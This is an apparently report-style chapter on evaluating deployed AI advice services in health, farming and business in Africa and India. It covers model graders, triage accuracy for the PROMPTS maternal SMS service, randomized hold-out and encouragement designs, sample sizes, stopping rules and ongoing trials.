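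Experts need to see the final answers because improving one component may not improve what the user receives. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. When its developers replaced the program that searches the medical documents, the new one found relevant passages more reliably, but the answers didn't improve.

The model can also change between testing and release. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal health chatbot for India that was tested before release with GPT-4-Turbo, but the version launched in January 2026 used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change could affect safety, because 160 of the 263 times the test system told a user to seek care, it did so after checking the model's draft reply, and a different model writes different drafts. The team set up weekly monitoring of the live service for safety, language and technical failures.

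### Using another model as the grader

Having experts read answers is slow, so many teams use a second language model to grade them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that these graders agreed moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but agreement varied a lot with the task, the scoring rule and the model.

The first grader for MATRI agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated guidance specific to India as wrong. A team that followed its scores would have made the chatbot less suitable for Indian women. Jha and colleagues then gave the grader the guideline passages that the chatbot had retrieved and told it to judge whether they supported the answer, which substantially improved the grading. However, if a retrieved guideline is outdated, a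 grader with these instructions will still approve an answer based on it.

Experts also graded 59 of the chatbot's answers. For correctness, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.31 between the grader and the experts, and 0.45 between the experts themselves. For fit to local conditions, the figures were closer, at 0.34 and 0.37. The grader's scores were usually only slightly off, which is good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot but gives less confidence that it would find a rare dangerous answer.

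Simple agreement is a poor test of a grader when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose a service sends 10,000 answers, of which 110 are unsafe. A grader flags 80% of the unsafe answers and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 88 | 22 |
| Safe answers | 495 | 9,395 |

This grader judges 94.8% of the answers correctly, less than the 98.9% a grader would get by approving everything. It is still valuable, because experts who read the 583 answers it flagged would find 88 unsafe ones. They should also read a random sample of the other 9,417, since that is the only way to find out which kinds of unsafe answers the grader misses.

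A team should measure how many unsafe answers its grader misses and how many safe ones it flags, separately for each language. If the grader catches all of 30 known unsafe answers, it probably misses fewer than about 10% of such answers. But if 1.1% of answers are unsafe, experts would have to read around 2,700 random answers to find 30. They could instead create unsafe answers, for example by changing a dose in a good reply, although these planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

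### Graders in less-used languages

Automated grading is most tempting in languages with few available experts, but often nobody has checked how well it works in those languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used models as graders. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba were the only sub-Saharan African languages in any of them. Eight papers never checked the grader against human judgments or known answers, and three of those used it on languages with little digital text. Another team built a grader for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

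*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested language models as graders of the same content in different languages. Their judgements changed with the language and were least consistent in languages with little digital text. Larger models and models trained for many languages did no better.

Model graders sometimes give higher scores than people and sometimes lower, so a team can't correct them by subtracting a point from every score. The 2026 survey cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when people disagreed, particularly in less-used languages. But in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covered language lessons in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did. The gap was larger in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic or Somali. A grader that is too harsh in Yoruba and about right in Amharic would make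 the Yoruba service look worse than it is.

These problems don't justify giving up on automated grading in these languages, a conclusion that *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) explicitly rejects. The paper recommends checking both the grader and its instructions in each language before use. Newer models will probably grade better, but someone who speaks the language still has to confirm that they do.

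### PROMPTS: 15,000 questions a day

The Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a free text message service for pregnant women and new mothers. It began by sending appointment reminders, and women started replying with questions. The service now gets 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). By 20 November 2026 it had reached 4.4 million mothers in Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania, according to Williams's *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (2026).

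A model first sorts each message by topic and urgency. It flags about 7% as potentially urgent, and these go straight to a queue for nurses, who can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. The system answers common questions automatically and passes on those it can't answer with confidence. After each reply, it asks the woman whether it answered her question.

Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to answer questions, monitor the service and audit its replies around the clock. If 7% of 15,000 daily questions are urgent, the nurses have about 1,050 urgent questions a day, or 58 each, in addition to auditing routine replies.

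The most detailed published test of the sorting is from 2023 and covers an older model. Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *TRIM-AI*, used 107,714 messages that helpdesk staff had sorted into 58 categories, and held back a fifth of them for testing. The model scored 0.774 on F1, which combines precision (the share of messages put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of a category's messages that the model finds). Precision for bleeding was 0.783, so about a fifth of the messages labelled as bleeding were about something else, which wastes some of a nurse's time. The paper gives recall only for all categories together, so it doesn't show what share of women's messages about bleeding the model missed.

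Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test that randomly assigned 7,311 messages to the new model or the one it replaced. They report that the new model was about 17% more accurate at predicting high-risk conditions. But when asked whether the reply had answered their question, 79.5% of women said yes with the new model and 78.9% with the old one. The most striking result was a gain of 40 percentage points for questions about jaundice in babies, but the percentages behind it could come from as few as nine messages.

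More recent figures are higher. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, gives an accuracy of 85%. In Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, Jacaranda's technology director puts accuracy at 90% to 93% for identifying the type and urgency of questions. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* describes the current system as based on Gemma, Google's family of open models. If 7% of messages are urgent, a system could reach 93% accuracy on urgency by calling every message routine. For this reason, IDinsight's *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, which tested a similar sorting model on 3,000 messages, reported a second measure alongside accuracy.

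### The urgent message that looks routine

An AI policy researcher quoted by NPR asked what would happen if a woman described something urgent and the system treated it as routine. There appears to be no published figure for how often this happens on PROMPTS today. Suppose the system missed one urgent message in ten. Of 1,050 urgent messages a day, it would put 105 among the roughly 14,000 marked routine. Nurses would have to read about 400 of those 14,000, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed urgent message.

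The question at the end of each reply gives the helpdesk another chance to catch bad advice. In the 2022 version, the helpdesk followed up if a woman answered no or didn't answer. This check would miss a woman who was wrongly reassured and answered yes.

MATRI's developers published the kind of figure missing for PROMPTS. In tests based on 150 invented patients in three languages, the chatbot failed to send 31 of 270 cases to care. Among the most urgent cases, it missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. Among real messages, 17 triggered a prepared response, and experts who reviewed their routing approved 15. Because the experts reviewed only those 17, they could find false alarms but not emergencies among the messages that triggered no prepared response.

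The best evidence on whether PROMPTS helps women comes from a randomized trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, followed 6,139 women and found gains of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations in areas such as knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care. They found no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, the outcome that sorting by urgency should most improve. The trial covered the whole service, including its reminders, and most of it predated the 2022 model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the current sorting.

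### A service that is slow but not offline

Jacaranda also tracks a "Health Score", which combines how long women take to enrol and data takes to pass between systems with the shares of women who consent, messages delivered and questions the helpdesk resolves. In Ghana, response times rose from under 2 seconds to a peak of 45 seconds within a month, although the usual monitors showed nothing offline. Williams reports that about 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers had no recorded pregnancy status, and the system kept trying to process their records, which slowed it down for everyone.

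In 2024, staff noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. The logs showed that the women were repeating questions, because they were waiting for the helpdesk to reply. A message count alone would have made them look like the service's most enthusiastic users. Jacaranda trained the model to answer more topics itself, which shortened the wait. Nurses then saw fewer of those questions, so auditing the automatic replies became more important.

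None of the five measures in the Health Score shows whether an answer is correct, so a service could score well while giving every mother wrong answers in under two seconds.

### Who is supposed to check

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models (models that can handle images or sound as well as text) recommends that governments require independent audits after release when such models are used in health care on a large scale. It also recommends that the published results be broken down by user characteristics such as age or disability. These recommendations are not binding unless a country adopts them.

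Medical device rules are binding where they apply. In the European Union, for example, manufacturers must keep collecting safety data on a device after they sell it. But whether software counts as a device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A tool that comments on diagnoses is much more likely to qualify than a general chatbot, even if people ask both about the same symptoms. Farming and business advice falls outside these rules.

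The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry body, publishes voluntary guidance that divides testing between the developer and the organisation that deploys the system. Under its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, developers compare versions of a model and share the results with clients before release, while the deploying organisation collects feedback and makes refinements after a pilot. CHAI's framework for clinical decision support calls for checking whether accuracy is equal across groups such as age and gender. A Kenyan service would also need to compare accuracy across languages and channels.

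Model developers publish studies of how people use their chatbots, but these mostly sort conversations by topic and purpose. They can show that many people ask about health, but not how many got safe answers in Hausa. A charity that builds on a commercial model is often the only party with both the conversations and access to people who can judge them, so checking the answers usually falls to the charity, whatever the guidance says.

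### Which failures a reader can see

| Failure | Would an audit of the text catch it? |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice, such as a wrong dose | Yes, if the sample is large enough |
| Errors in speech recognition or translation | Yes, if the grader speaks the language and hears the recording |
| A question the model should have asked | Yes, if the grading form includes it |
| Advice the user can't carry out | In part: a local grader knows the shops but not the user's savings |
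| Poor choices from a reasonable list | No |
| Different results from similar advice | No |

In clinics, reviewers can also check what staff did with the advice, as Agweyu and colleagues did for 1,469 visits in Kenya, but they can't see symptoms that nobody wrote down.

Reading the conversations would not have revealed the harm to weaker business owners in Kenya. An audit that compares types of users can show that one group gets worse answers, but these owners received much the same answers as stronger ones. A grader who read Wanjiru's conversation might notice that the model never asked why her customers had stopped coming, but wouldn't know that she chose the discount or that she earned less that month.

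## Measuring outcomes after release

To find out that Wanjiru earned less because of the advice, someone would have to measure her profit and compare it with the profits of similar shopkeepers who didn't have the advice. A service that is already running can create such a comparison by withholding access from a random group, rolling out access in random order, or, if it is open to everyone, encouraging randomly chosen people to use it.

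### A random hold-out group

A hold-out group consists of users chosen at random to receive a system, or a new version of it, later than everyone else. A farm advice service could run one like this:

1. When a farmer registers, a computer assigns her by lottery to the service (95% of farmers) or to the hold-out group (5%).
2. Farmers in the hold-out group keep whatever they had before, such as a weekly text message, until after the harvest.
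3. Interviewers call random samples of equal size from both groups and ask the same questions about the harvest.
4. Researchers compare the full samples, including farmers who were offered the service and never used it.
5. The hold-out farmers then get the service, and the lottery starts again with new registrations.

This estimates the average effect of being offered the service instead of the text message. Leaving out the farmers who never used the service would bias the comparison, because those who use it are probably more motivated or richer than average.

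Repeating the lottery every season measures the version of the service that is running now, whereas a single trial may have tested a model that nobody uses any more. But people in the hold-out group can also use general chatbots, as more than a third of the comparison group in the Kenyan business trial did every week. The Agency Fund (2025), which supports organisations that build AI services for poorer countries, recommends measuring what other help both groups have. Without that information, evaluators can't tell whether a shrinking effect means that the service got worse or that its users' alternatives got better.

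The Agency Fund also advises teams to keep some users on an older version and record which version each person used. Comparing these groups estimates only the difference between versions. If the old version lowers shopkeepers' profits by 5% and the new one lowers them by 2%, the new one will look like an improvement of three percentage points even though both do harm.

IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* therefore proposes first comparing users with people who don't have the service, then testing new versions against old ones and adding any gains to the first estimate. If the first version raised yields by 4% and two later changes added 1% and 2%, the total would be about 7%. This total relies on the first estimate, which can go out of date, so IDinsight recommends a new comparison with non-users once the users, the product or the alternatives have changed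 enough.

### A roll-out in random order

Many organisations can't introduce a tool everywhere at once. A network that can train staff at only ten of its 40 clinics each quarter can choose the order by lottery. It then measures the same outcome at all 40 clinics every quarter and compares the clinics that have the tool with those still waiting. The comparison has to be within the same quarter because malaria and other diseases vary with the season.

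This design can estimate effects only for as long as the last clinics wait. *Real-World Challenges to Randomization and Their Solutions* (Heard, O'Toole et al., 2017) describes a study of home computers in which one group of students received a computer at the start of the school year and the other at the end. The researchers surveyed everyone just before the second group got theirs. They could measure effects over one year but not two, since by then every student had a computer.

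A roll-out can also be too fast to measure some outcomes. If a farm service reaches every village within three months, no village is still waiting at harvest, so the design can't measure the effect on yields. People who know that something is coming may also change their behaviour before it arrives. Heard and colleagues describe parents who put off buying a computer because the study will provide one, which makes the study's computers look more useful than they are.

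### Random encouragement

When anyone can download a chatbot, researchers can't keep a control group from using it. They can still choose people at random and encourage them to use it, for instance by helping them install it, and then compare everyone they encouraged with everyone they didn't.

Suppose 50% of the encouraged farmers use the chatbot and 20% of the others do, and the encouraged group harvests 1.5% more on average. The encouragement raised use by 30 percentage points, so the estimated effect of using the chatbot is

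1.5% ÷ 0.30 = 5%.

This applies to farmers who used the chatbot because of the encouragement. Farmers who would have used it anyway may gain more or less.

For the estimate to be valid, the encouragement must affect the harvest only through chatbot use. Free mobile data that farmers can use for any purpose would break this condition, because a farmer could also look up prices or call a buyer. Data that works only in the chatbot app would be safer. The encouragement also shouldn't discourage some people from using the chatbot, as a letter with an accusing tone might.

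The design needs many more people when encouragement is weak, because halving the difference in use between the two groups quadruples the number required. A difference of 30 percentage points requires about 11 times as many people as a trial in which everyone in one group uses the service and nobody in the other does. A difference of 2 points requires 2,500 times as many. FarmerChat may have a strong encouragement available, since the Center for Global Development reports that waiving data charges through one telephone company coincided with a 31% increase in queries.

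### When it is fair to make people wait

An organisation can justify withholding a service if it can't yet serve everyone, or if informed people reasonably disagree about whether the service is better than what users already have. 3ie, which promotes the evaluation of development programmes, hosts a discussion of such disagreement. The disagreement has to be about how well the service works in ordinary use, so success in a small, closely supervised study doesn't resolve it.

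Scarcity is a weak reason to withhold a language model from a hold-out group when its answers cost less than a cent, though it may apply to the nurses who handle urgent messages. Disagreement about whether the advice helps is usually a better reason. After the Kenyan business trial, nobody can assume that a shopkeeper in the hold-out group would be better off with the advice.

Some changes shouldn't wait for a trial. If a new version corrects a wrong dose or a wrong emergency number, every user should get it the same day. Delay can do harm even when the order is random, because the people at the end of the queue lose months of a service that works. 3ie suggests that researchers consider giving the comparison group equal help in another form and discuss in advance how soon that group will get the service if it proves better. Encouragement raises the fewest objections because it takes nothing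 away from anyone.

### Follow-up calls and spot checks

Almost any service can call a random sample of its users and ask what happened, even if it can't run an experiment. In a study by Agweyu and colleagues, research assistants tried again every day when a patient didn't answer, and they lost touch with fewer than 1% of patients. In the earlier study at the same clinics, only about 39% answered.

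Even that small loss could matter because treatment failure was rare. The assistants lost track of 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. If all of them had failed treatment, the failure rates would have been 3.4% and 2.6% instead of 2.2% and 2.0%. That assumption is extreme, but a survey that misses most patients can't rule out much milder versions of it.

Regular calls can also show when treatment starts failing more often. Suppose a clinic network reaches 500 random patients a month, and treatment normally fails for about 10 of them (2%). If the network investigates whenever it counts 18 or more failures, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every six years. If the failure rate doubles to 4%, the network has about a 70% chance of noticing in any given month. It would rarely notice a rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. A high count also doesn't identify the cause,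 which might be a new version of the model or an outbreak of flu.

Spot checks compare the advice or the treatment with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the Kenyan trial, 59 of the patients checked had received malaria medicine, and 13 of those 59 had tested negative or not had a test. A clinic can count such cases from its own records. Where nobody ordered a test, it can offer one to a random sample of patients, as the researchers in Kano did. An agronomist could visit a random sample of fields and weigh the maize from a marked square in each. This costs more than a telephone call but doesn't depend on a farmer's memory or politeness.

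### How many patients it takes

To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 7.85 is the square of the 2.8 standard errors that a true effect must reach. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800.

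This assumes that chance assigns each patient separately. In a clinic it usually assigns clinicians, and one clinician's patients tend to have similar results because they share her habits. If each clinician sees m patients and the correlation between their results is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1).

With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.89, and each group needs about 20,400 patients. That is about 227 clinicians in each group, more than four times as many as took part in the Kenyan trial.

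| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, assigned separately | Patients per group, assigned by clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.84% | 115,000 | 218,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their study around the first row. They assumed a factor of 1.5, allowed for patients lost to follow-up, and aimed for 9,000 patients in total. Studying deaths and hospital stays would have required over 100,000.

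Each additional patient of the same clinician adds less information. At a correlation of 0.01, 90 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 48 unrelated patients, 1,000 provide as much as 91, and no number provides more than 100 would. A network with money for more follow-up calls should therefore spread them over more clinicians.

The correlation can be far above 0.01. *Continuous quality improvement interventions to improve long-term outcomes of antiretroviral therapy* cites values of 0.20 to 0.30 for several outcomes in clinics in the Democratic Republic of Congo. At 0.20, with 90 patients in each cluster, the figure of 10,800 would become about 203,000. Those correlations were within whole clinics and came from HIV care, so they may not apply to treatment failure in Nairobi. Still, a team that guesses 0.01 without checking may run a trial that is much too small.

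A large chatbot has an advantage here because it can assign each user separately to the treatment or comparison group. Holding out 1% of FarmerChat's 1.6 million farmers would give a comparison group of 16,000. Finding out what happened to them would be the expensive part.

### More frequent outcomes

Outcomes that occur more often need smaller samples. *Impact of mobile health-enhanced supportive supervision and supply chain management* describes a Zambian trial that measured whether health workers treated sick children appropriately, which they did about 60% of the time. The researchers planned to include about 3,840 children to detect an improvement of 15 percentage points, even though they assumed a correlation of 0.20.

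In the 2025 study at Penda's clinics, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. A trial that randomizes individual visits needs about 600 visits per group to detect a fall like that, and 10,800 per group to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%.

However, fewer errors may not mean more recoveries. Suppose one treatment error in 50 leads to a treatment failure that would not otherwise have happened. Eight fewer errors per 100 visits would then lower the failure rate by 0.16 percentage points, from 2.0% to 1.84%. Detecting that difference would take 115,000 patients per group, as the last row of the table shows. The Kenyan trial's results are therefore consistent with either a small benefit or none.

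The Center for Global Development suggests combining several early measures, such as repeat use and changes in behaviour, into an index that predicts the final outcome. IDinsight says a team should check the index against real outcomes in a full trial before relying on it. In the Kenyan business trial, an index based on whether owners used the adviser and acted on its advice would have predicted similar gains for weaker and stronger owners, although the weaker ones were losing money. A weekly question about sales would have been a better early measure for those owners, because sales are closer to what they wanted from the adviser.

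### Looking at the data before the end

A team running a trial should check the results before it ends, in case users are losing money or getting sicker. But each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. If the team tests for a difference at the 5% threshold at five evenly spaced times, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. With ten tests, the chance is about 19%.

Stopping rules deal with this by requiring stronger evidence early. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming rule, a trial with a single check halfway through stops for harm then only if the estimated harm is at least 2.37 standard errors. At the end, about 1.68 standard errors is enough. These thresholds keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

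A rule for stopping a trial early can miss serious harm to a minority if it is applied to all participants together. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants in which the treatment harmed 10% of them and had no effect on the rest. Even when the harm was one standard deviation, the rule stopped the trial at the halfway check less than 20% of the time.

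Halfway through the trial, the average harm over 1,000 people is 0.1 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.063. The expected result is 1.6 standard errors, well short of the 2.37 needed to stop the trial. Among the 100 people in the harmed group, the harm is 1 standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.2. That is 5 standard errors, so checking this group alone would almost always stop the trial.

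In the Kenyan business trial, the average effect was slightly positive, so a rule based on the average would not have triggered a stop. The loss among the weaker half of owners was about 2.9 standard errors by the end. With half as many owners it would have been about 2.1, so checking that group halfway through would probably have missed the harm too, though a final check would have caught it. A service that keeps adding users can keep checking if its rule accounts for the number of checks.

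The team should choose which groups to check separately before it sees any results. Baseline performance, schooling and language are sensible ways to define them. For harm that nobody anticipated, Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH. It uses machine learning to estimate how likely the treatment is to harm each participant, based on other participants' results, and then gives more weight to those with a higher estimated risk. It needs enough data, and it can't find a harmed group if nothing in the data distinguishes its members from other participants. Once a team finds a harmed group, it may be able to withdraw the advice from those users and keep it for the others.

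When outcomes are rare, counting them isn't enough to detect harm. In the Kenyan clinic trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. If the tool had doubled the failure rate from 2% to 4%, the board would have seen about 20 failures with the tool and 10 without it, a difference of 1.9 standard errors. The board's review of individual cases protected patients more, because the researchers had to report every death and other serious event within 48 hours.

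### What funders ask for

Funders have begun to agree on which evaluations they expect. In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues proposed four levels of evaluation, from the model's answers to the user's income or health, that now structure the Center for Global Development's playbook. They advise funders not to demand a trial of outcomes before a product works and people use it. One practical reason, according to the Agency Fund, is that such trials often cost millions of dollars.

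Under that order, the Kenyan business adviser would have passed the first three levels even though it harmed weaker owners. Center for Global Development's *The London Convening*, an account of a meeting of 30 experts in December 2025, does warn that a product can help the average user and harm particular groups. The playbook recommends that teams track at least one early sign of harm and make trials large enough to measure results for groups such as women. Teams could address that concern cheaply by building a small hold-out group into the service from the start, which the Agency Fund also recommends, and measuring outcomes in it long before anyone pays for a full trial.

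IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* points out that the four levels follow the user, who isn't always the person meant to benefit. A midwife may use a tool perfectly and refer more women with dangerous pregnancies to a hospital that has no beds for them. IDinsight recommends checking whether everyone else the outcome depends on can do their part before judging the tool by its results.

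### Trials under way

According to J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), there are still few completed studies of whether AI programmes improve people's lives. Several are now under way in farming.

Abate (2025, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*) registered a trial of FarmerChat that runs until March 2027 in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. In half of the villages, farmers get help installing the app and advice on how to ask it questions. Within each group, half of the villages are shown a video of a local farmer, meant to raise aspirations. If farmers in the villages without help can download the app themselves, the trial works like an encouragement design, and its statistical power depends on how many more farmers use the app because of the help.

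The trial's main outcomes are use of advice, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and farmers' control over decisions. Harvests and income are secondary. With 3,000 observations, five per village, the trial should detect an average effect of about 0.12 standard deviations if 10% of the variation lies between villages. According to The Agency Fund, Digital Green aims to raise participating farmers' incomes by 30% by 2028. Suppose this equals 0.3 standard deviations and the help with installation raises use by 40 percentage points. The difference between the two groups of villages would then be 0.12 standard deviations, so the trial could only just detect an effect as large as the goal. It could also detect a gap between weaker and stronger farmers of around 0.2 to 0.25, slightly smaller than the gap in the Kenyan business trial, though the public registration doesn't list a comparison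 between weaker and stronger farmers.

In northern Nigeria, Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, are testing advice about risk with 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages, until December 2027. Every household can use a chatbot, and each of the four versions of the programme covers 60 villages:

- The basic chatbot recommends fertiliser and gives a single estimate of the return.
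- A second version also explains how much harvests and prices can vary, and what the farmer stands to gain or lose.
- Some farmers with the second version also watch a short video about risk.
- Others instead play a game in which they invest in fertiliser, see how the season turns out and learn to ask the chatbot about the odds.

The trial's main outcomes include yields and profit margins. It could show whether farmers like Akinyi make better decisions when they know what they might lose. It can't show whether any of the chatbots is better than having no chatbot, because every group has one. The trial also leaves out farmers without Android phones, because the chatbot runs on Telegram on Android.

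A smaller Kenyan pilot addresses missing supplies. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a WhatsApp chatbot that advises farmers and tells local sellers what those farmers are asking about, so that the sellers can stock the right products. The pilot runs until January 2027, and a full trial is due to test the advice with and without the messages to sellers.

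### Matching signals to failures

The table lists the failures in the order they arise between the question and the result. The delays are rough estimates for a service with some staff.

| Failure | Cheapest signal that would reveal it | Delay | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition or translation changes the question | A native speaker listens to a random sample of calls | Days | Callers who hung up before asking |
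| The user leaves out a decisive fact and the model doesn't ask | Graders check a sample of conversations for the missing question | Days | Facts that the grader wouldn't think of either |
| Spelling, tone or signs of schooling change the answer | Staff send the same question in several styles | Hours | Whether the difference harmed anyone |
| The model gives harmful advice | Local experts read a random sample of replies | Weeks | Rare errors, and errors that the experts share |
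| The system treats an urgent message as routine | Nurses read a random sample of routine messages | Days | Most individual emergencies |
| The user lacks the money or supplies to follow the advice | Interviewers call and ask what the user did and what got in the way | Weeks | Users too embarrassed to mention money |
| Users choose badly from a reasonable list, and weaker users lose | A hold-out group reports sales and profit, split by baseline performance | Two months or more | Small losses, and the reason for them |
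| Students do well only with the model's help | A test without the model, compared with a hold-out group | A school term | Effects on later learning |
| Clinic staff ignore good warnings | Records show how many red warnings staff left unresolved | One day | Whether each warning was right |
| Clinic staff accept bad advice or a mistaken green tick | Doctors compare notes from before and after the advice | Weeks | Symptoms that nobody wrote down |
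| Reviewers prefer a plan that is no better for the patient | Laboratory tests on a random sample of patients | Days | Conditions without a quick test |
| Notes improve but patients don't recover more often | Follow-up calls to patients with and without the tool | Two weeks per patient, months in total | Small benefits, rare harms and late effects |
| Dissatisfied users leave without complaining | Interviewers call a random sample of former users | Weeks | Errors that the users never noticed |
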